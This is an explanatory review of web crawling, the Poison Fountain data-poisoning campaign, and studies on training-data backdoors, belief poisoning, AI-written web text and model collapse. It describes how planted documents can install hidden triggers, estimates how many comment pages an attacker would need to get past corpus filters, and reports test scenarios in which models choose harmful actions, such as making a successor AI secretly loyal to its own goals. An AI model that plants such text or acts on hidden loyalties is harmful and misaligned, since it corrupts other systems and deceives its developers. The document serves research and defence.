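Some large crawlers apparently have high limits on how many pages they request from one site. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for an invented company, with a practically endless archive and no measures to slow or block bots. The site answered a billion requests in five months. OpenAI's GPTBot made 151 million of them and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million, while Google's crawlers made fewer than 6 million.

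Even so, the trap was probably a small burden on the AI companies. A billion requests in five months is about 6.7 million a day. In March 2025, AI crawlers were already sending about 7,500 times as many, more than 50 billion a day, to Cloudflare's network alone. The site's owner also has to pay for the traffic. Silvers relied on donated computers and bandwidth, and at one point a crawler he attributes to Alibaba overwhelmed the server.

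Other tools hide a page's text from crawlers instead of flooding them. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) reports on a font that lets people read the real text while scrapers collect nonsense. Screen readers for blind visitors, and agents sent to read the page, would probably get the nonsense too.

### Poison Fountain

The Poison Fountain campaign, which began around the start of 2026, openly aims to damage AI models by corrupting their training data. Its service generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors, which supporters feed to AI crawlers through their own websites. A source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the campaign was inspired by research suggesting that even a small amount of malicious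 data can affect a model.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found errors in 68% of those, most often faulty logic. One otherwise ordinary sports report named a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros.

The campaign seems to depend heavily on its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum. Across the 25 Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, only 4.6% of the actions against AI that people discussed involved poisoning data. Users there disagreed about whether AI developers' filters would remove the planted text.

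TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that if the poisoning worked, chatbot users would get wrong answers, including people who had nothing to do with collecting the data. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Poisoning might also harm the wrong developers, since a large company can afford better filters than a university that trains an open model.

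Several apparent successes of data poisoning did not involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The false claim probably came from retrieval. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* uses Germain's invented hot-dog contest as its example, but chatbots repeated that story within 24 hours, so they must have found it by searching.

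### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text it takes to affect a model in training. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They seeded each model's training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a rare trigger phrase to random text. A model that had learned the link wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish.

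The attack worked with 250 planted documents at every model size, but not with 100. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. The number of documents this requires is:

n = f × T / L

Here f is the share, T is the number of tokens in the corpus and L is the average length of a planted document, which was 1,680 tokens in the experiment. The last row of the table illustrates a much larger corpus.

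| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |
| A larger model | 15 trillion | about 8.9 million | not tested |

If a fixed number of planted documents is enough for an attack, a larger corpus doesn't make a model safer. It may even make the attack easier, since the developer has to collect text from more places. A larger corpus would help if attackers needed a fixed share of it, because few people could plant millions of documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may roughly cancel out the dilution.

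The number is only approximately constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. Nobody has published a comparable test on models as large as today's leading ones.

The newer paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied more dangerous behaviour, and found that planted text could make an agent take a harmful action when a trigger appeared. The effect survived later training on clean data and grew with model size up to 4 billion parameters. In the main tests, however, the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

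### Why beliefs are harder to change

A trigger phrase that makes a model produce gibberish is weak evidence about whether planted text can change its beliefs or values. The phrase is so rare that the 250 documents are practically the only training text that contains it, and nothing else contradicts them. A false claim about a vaccine or a war has to compete with thousands of other documents. The fixed-number result is therefore most relevant to subjects that few others write about, as with data voids in search.

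The trigger also left the models' other answers unchanged. Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether the triggers would survive post-training, the later stage when developers turn a program that continues text into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

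Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came closer to testing beliefs. They trained models on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They gave each model pairs of sentences identical except for the swapped company names and measured how often it gave the promoted company's version a higher probability. An unbiased model would score about 50%. These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

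| Planted share of training tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The planted texts clearly shifted the model's preferences at first, but post-training removed most of the effect. The remaining differences are only two or three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 20 test pairs for each pair of companies.

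I estimate from the corpus size that the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

It was enough to install a trigger completely, but moved the preference by only 11 points before post-training and about 2 points afterwards. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough.

### Text about how AI behaves

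Many web pages discuss AI, including stories about machines that deceive or attack people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on such text learn to behave that way. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the training text. One set described AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the other described AI systems behaving well in the same situations.

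The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before post-training. The added documents covered the situations drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

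| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. They also worked in situations the added documents had not covered, where the bad examples made no difference.

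The second row is the most relevant to the existing web, because the researchers removed text that nobody had planted. Ordinary discussion of AI apparently made the model more likely to choose harmful actions. But the filter removed about 9% of the main training data, including harmless discussion, so the result does not show that frightening stories alone were responsible.

Post-training reduced some of these differences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had read ordinary web text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read the good examples. The model that had read the extra bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But when they added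 bad examples only near the end of the main training, some of the harm persisted.

The test was fairly simple, since the models chose between two written options rather than acting over a long task. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers trained each version only once and used less extensive post-training than large AI companies do. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can influence a model's choices, but the size of the effect in a current commercial model is unknown.

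### Writing for future models

Some people write in the hope that future models will learn from their work. Tice and colleagues say essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers nostalgebraist and Janus inspired their research. They also thank Aaron Silverbook and his team at Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories about AI behaving well, which they used in some experiments.

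Those stories reached the models because the researchers chose to include them. A writer who publishes on the web has much less influence. A million words about kind and honest AI is about 1.3 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens to each model's training text, more than 4,000 times as much. A developer can easily add that much text, which is more than one writer could publish.

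A writer has a better chance of influencing what a model learns about a subject that few others cover. If a small museum publishes a careful account of its boatbuilding collection, that page may be nearly everything a later model reads about the collection. The museum can do this openly and honestly, so readers can check the account and developers can decide whether they want it. A campaign like Poison Fountain has to hide its errors from developers, who would remove the text if they recognised it.

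### What gets past the filters

Planted text can affect a model only if it survives the steps between a web page and a training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to comments posted on other people's sites. They avoided posting anything on real sites and instead replaced existing comments in archived pages, then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters behind an open training corpus:

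P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)

The three probabilities were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%, or one page in 750. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for automated software. The true success rate may be lower, since many sites have spam protection that isn't visible in the archived pages.

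Deduplication removed none of the planted comments, probably because each was a small part of a different page. Ordinary web advertisements didn't get through, because scripts load them. TIME's advertisements for AI agents are part of the text, so they don't have this limitation.

Filters for code miss errors, as filters for ordinary text do. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a published set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. However, those filters belong to a pipeline that takes code from public repositories, so code on a web page would not reach them unless somebody uploaded it to one. In one test, only 16.4% of tarpit text passed, mainly because of a superficial formatting problem. Once the researchers fixed the formatting, most of the nonsense passed.

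Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, partly to improve the style. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish and similar triggers but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The rewriting model probably discards random characters as noise but keeps false claims that are fluently written.

Developers could handle comments separately from a page's main text, or compare copies from different dates and look more closely at recent additions. They could also use a language model to look for mistakes, but this isn't yet reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

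### Traces in real training data

Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct decoy documents in Common Crawl's public archives for January to June 2026. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's own tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. All came from sites run by the tools' developers. The researchers could search only for sites that people had disclosed on Reddit, so they may have missed many others.

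They also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb. Developers who trained on the full corpus probably included that page, but a single page of nonsense among billions is very unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

There is no public evidence that AI Labyrinth, a tarpit or Poison Fountain has changed a released model. Souly, Hu, Graf, Tice and their colleagues changed only models that they had trained or modified for research. The closest case outside the laboratory is probably the Llama model that DFRLab tested, which could reproduce a Russian state media article almost word for word. Nobody has shown that the article was written for AI systems or that it changed the views expressed in the model's answers.

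The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because most large developers don't publish their training data. Ordinary tests of a model's knowledge or code might reveal widespread errors, but they would miss a hidden trigger, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the right phrase.

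## AI-written pages as input to later models

Most AI-written text reaches later models without anyone planting it. Suppose a travel blogger asks a chatbot for the best small museums on the coast and publishes the answer as an article, perhaps tuned to what answer engines usually cite. When someone else asks the same question, an answer engine may retrieve the article and repeat its list. A training crawler may also collect it for a model released a year later. The output of either system can become another blogger's article, and a museum that the first chatbot left out gets a little harder to find each time.

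### How much of the web AI writes

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) that about 35% of newly published English pages were AI-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They took monthly samples from the Internet Archive and ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite puts the share at 50% for new English articles, hardly changed since early 2025. Graphite counted only dated pages whose code labels them as articles, so its sample probably leans towards professionally run blogs.

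The share of all existing pages is lower, because many are older than ChatGPT. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, put it at 10% of English pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated 24% for pages in all languages. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites whose informative text is mostly machine-written.

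| Study | What it counted | AI-written share | Errors of the detection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% | Pangram did best in the researchers' own comparison |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | Flagged 1.4–1.8% of human articles, missed 0.1–2.0% of AI ones |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, January–July 2026 | 20.9% | Flagged 0.12% of human sites, missed about 2% of those by older models |
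| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Flagged about 1% of human pages |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected for both kinds of error |

The last two results conflict more than the table suggests. For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, three times the Pew figure, although both teams used Common Crawl's archive and the same open version of Pangram. One reason is that the Pew figure includes no correction for AI text that the detector missed. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share a of the human ones and catches a share s of the AI ones, the true share is:

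(f − a) / (s − a)

In tests on text unlike its training data, the open detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written English. At that detection rate, with 10% of pages flagged and a 1% false-positive rate, the corrected Pew figure is still only about 13%.

A bigger reason is probably the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the archive. If the excluded pages contained no AI text, the 32.8% would shrink to roughly 19% of all English pages. The two teams also set different thresholds for calling a page AI-written. Estimates from an eighth to a third of English pages are therefore defensible, depending mainly on whether nearly empty pages count.

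Estimates for languages other than English are less reliable. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in the non-English tests. It also flagged as AI-written 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, though people must have written almost all of them. Visokay and colleagues used these old pages to measure and subtract false alarms, but they had no comparable check on how much recent AI text the detector misses in languages such as Japanese or Spanish.

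AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of domains and 11.6% in the most connected. The share is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov. A developer who favours well-known or educational sites will therefore collect less AI text than one who collects pages without regard to their source.

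People who want advertising revenue publish many of the AI-written pages on the web. Researchers He and Govindan found 18 sites that send their advertising revenue to one Google account and together have more than 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

### AI-written sources in AI answers

Answer engines already cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the engines' ordinary websites. They could extract text from 19,154 of the cited pages, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

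The true shares are probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the overall share would be about 23%.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher figure for ChatGPT. For about 1,000 questions, the detector GPTZero classified 38.9% of the cited pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference, since the two detectors performed almost equally on the 105 articles. Most of Druck and Smith's questions ask for comparisons of products, businesses or other named things, which marketers have a strong incentive to write about. In June the share was 45.8% for those questions and 27.5% for the rest.

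Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which sells help with appearing in AI answers. Their result is hard to reconcile with Graphite's statement, based on an earlier study, that AI-written articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT. The engine or the web may have changed between the two studies, but Graphite has not explained the difference.

Ordinary search results contain AI text too. The researchers He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 wikiHow titles in 2025, and 63.5% of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top 20 results. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. An answer engine that relies on a search index like Bing's will keep retrieving them unless it filters them out itself.

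### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* on what they called model collapse, which can happen when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. As Druck and Smith summarise it, the text becomes less varied and eventually no longer resembles the original data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that add up over generations of models. A finite sample never represents its source perfectly. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, however much data it is trained on. Training may also not find the best version of the model.

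The first kind is enough to cause collapse. Druck and Smith give the example of a fair die rolled ten times without a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. A new die weighted to match those ten rolls has zero probability of showing a 2, and so does every later die made this way. A rarely mentioned museum can drop out of a model's knowledge in much the same way.

A bell curve shows the gradual version. Suppose a "model" consists only of a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. This method measures the spread around the sample's own mean. The sample's mean is always a little closer to the numbers than the true mean is, so on average the new variance is too small by a factor of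 1 − 1/n. After t generations, the expected variance is:

V(t) = V(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100 and t = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains on average. A few runs that keep much more variance pull up that average, and the median is only about 13%. The curve's mean also drifts from the true value, by an expected squared distance equal to the other 63% of the original variance, so later generations tend to be both narrower and off-centre.

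The result depends heavily on sample size. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance after a hundred generations is still 99% of the original. Large language models train on enormous samples, so sampling error alone should do little harm to subjects that millions of pages cover. It could do more harm to a subject like the small museum's boatbuilding collection, where the sample may be only three pages.

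### When new data joins the old

In the bell-curve example, every generation throws away all earlier data, including the original real numbers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that if developers instead keep the old data and add the new output to it, the error stays below a fixed limit, however many generations follow.

A simpler version of the bell curve shows why. Hold the variance fixed at V and let each generation estimate only the mean, starting from n real numbers. If each new batch of n replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh sampling error of V/n. After t generations, the expected squared error is:

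V × t / n

If the batches accumulate instead, the newest is only 1/t of the data in generation t. It moves the estimate by only 1/t of its own error, which becomes 1/t² after squaring. The total is:

(V / n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds about 1.645. With n = 100 and t = 100, replacement gives an expected squared error of V, so the estimate is typically off by one standard deviation. Accumulation gives about 0.016V. The synthetic numbers are equally unreliable in both cases, so the difference comes from the assumption that the original real numbers remain in the data, even though they make up only 1% of it by the end.

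*Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result for linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. It proves that if new data replaces old, the error grows without limit with probability one, and that keeping the old data alongside the new avoids this.

Even a limited error can be large: in the example, 10,000 real numbers would have reduced the error to 0.0001V, about 1/160 of the error from the accumulated mixture of 100 real and 9,900 synthetic numbers. The synthetic numbers do little damage here, but they add no information about the true mean, so a developer who mistook them for new evidence would be much too confident in the estimate.

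The web falls between the two cases. Old pages stay in Common Crawl's archive, which resembles accumulation. But developers who want current information prefer recent pages, a growing share of which are AI-written, and many newspapers no longer let crawlers collect new articles.

### What later work found

Later studies disagree about how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), on a type of model often used to make images, notes that results from mixing real and synthetic data vary widely. In some experiments a little synthetic data significantly reduced quality, while in others real data limited or prevented the damage.

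The type of error probably explains some of the disagreement. Suppose a fresh 10% of each generation's data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. In the simplified bell curve, random errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error levels off at about 5.3V/n. If each round of training also shifts the estimate by b in the same direction, each generation inherits 90% of the accumulated shift and adds another b, so the total approaches b/0.1, or ten times the shift from a single round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* describes a real error of this kind, an approximation called truncation that is enough by itself to make a model drift from the original data.

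According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research found that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep and how the amount of training data changes over time. The paper adds that biased selection can speed up collapse. That is a concern for the web because people don't choose at random which AI answers to publish. Selection could also help if people published only answers they had checked.

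The web itself shows some loss of variety but no clear loss of accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements or more uniform writing styles. These comparisons cover only 33 months, so they could easily miss a small effect, and the web changed in other ways over the same period.

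### Training on rewritten text deliberately

AI developers train models on AI-written text on purpose, and it often helps. In one method, rephrasing, a language model rewrites existing web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes prompts for rewriting pages as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers. A rambling page about a small museum's winter timetable might become a short question and answer about whether the museum opens on Mondays. In another method, a model writes textbook-style material without a source page.

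*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested mixtures with 10% to 90% rewritten text, and all of them did better than ordinary web text. The average test score rose from 13.8 with no rewritten text to a peak of 16.8 with 60–80%. The models still needed original pages for common-sense reasoning and variety of language.

Rewriting is most useful when real text is scarce. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of real text. Adding up to 32 rewrites of each document had the same effect as 1.48 times as much real text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the gains from a similar method persisted after fine-tuning in a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

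Companies also use such methods for commercial models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the developers of one rewriting system, reports that the system helped produce the seven trillion tokens used to train Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B. The developers also warn that careless rewriting can bring little benefit or even do harm. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest models.

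These results are compatible with the research on collapse because the conditions are very different. The developer starts from a chosen page, rewrites it once and keeps original text in the mixture. The developer then tests whether the new text helped and can discard it if it didn't. By contrast, the travel blogger's article isn't labeled as written by a chatbot. It may repeat an article that repeated an earlier answer, and nobody has tested whether a model learns anything useful from it.

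The distinction is becoming less clear as AI text spreads, because a developer who rewrites a recent web page may be rewriting another model's output. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting doesn't reliably remove false claims.

### The faster loop through retrieval

An answer engine can read its own earlier answers within days, without any new training. Druck and Smith simulated this by having a model answer each of 1,019 questions ten times from a set of real web pages. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, added the article to the pages and asked the question again. In the most realistic version, a search program chose which passages the model received in each of up to 30 rounds.

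When a question compared named things, the researchers counted its ten answers as collapsed if all ten mentioned exactly the same things. For other questions, they counted the answers as collapsed if another model judged every pair it compared to be paraphrases. In the largest test, the share of the 742 comparison questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% at the start to 74% at the end. Of all 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. There was no collapse when the researchers added no articles.

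One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. The ten initial answers varied, but after five rounds, each replacing one real page with an AI-written article, all ten answers listed the same people. One streamer went from appearing in half the answers to appearing in all of them, while another who had appeared often was no longer listed. Repeated runs ended with different lists, so chance partly determined which streamers remained.

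In this version of the test, replacing one real page with the model's own article raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 22.8%. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Even when Druck and Smith compared only pages that a model had rated equally highly for directness, organisation and relevance, the tested model cited its own articles almost three times as often as the original pages.

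In that experiment, AI-written pages had no measurable advantage once the researchers accounted for quality. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested the preference more directly in *AI–AI bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). They asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between items such as products, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models favoured the AI-written descriptions more strongly than people did, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*. The same pattern appeared for research abstracts and film summaries.

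The comparison with people matters because AI-written descriptions might be better, in which case people should prefer them about as strongly as models do. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", meaning that sellers might have to pay for AI writing just to compete. The models they named are old, and choosing between two descriptions is simpler than citing several pages, which may be why Druck and Smith found no general preference. Work from the University of Maryland (2026) suggests that a model used in hiring may favour résumés it wrote itself, which fits the narrower explanation.

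Druck and Smith's simulations used a tighter feedback loop than the web has. No new human articles appeared, and every added article answered exactly the question the model would face again. Live engines may also filter out near-copies. About 40% of the original pages in one set were already AI-written, yet only 3% of its questions had collapsed before the experiment began. AI-written sources evidently don't narrow answers quickly when they come from many authors and models.

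*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), by researchers at the search company NAVER, describes a second stage, beyond repetition, in which poor or deliberately harmful pages enter the results as AI text crowds out other sources. In experiments with hostile pages, a standard keyword ranking exposed about 19% of the harmful content. Ranking by language models suppressed more of it, so using a model to choose sources can also protect an answer.

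### Which steps researchers have observed

Researchers have observed the early steps of the loop on the real web. Models write a large share of new pages, answer engines cite some of them, and Common Crawl stores them where developers can collect them. Models have also shown a preference for AI-written text in controlled tests. But researchers have so far found the later steps, in which repeated reuse makes models or answers worse, only in experiments, simulations and mathematical analysis.

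Nobody has shown that AI text on the web has made a released language model worse. New models have generally become more capable as that text has spread, so any harm has been smaller than the gains from other improvements. A loss of knowledge about rare subjects could still go unnoticed, because general tests rarely cover them. Dolezal and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether collapse requires a model to train on its own predecessors' output or can occur when many different models train on one another's output.

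No one has shown that a live engine's answers converged because it had read its own earlier ones. Druck and Smith could recognise a model's own articles only because they had created those articles themselves. On the web, a person may take a list from a chatbot and write it up in their own words, and a detector would then miss the chatbot's contribution.

Detection is also getting harder. He and Govindan's method recognised nearly all the sites they made with Wix's AI builder in 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix updated the builder in September 2026. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for He and Govindan's open method.
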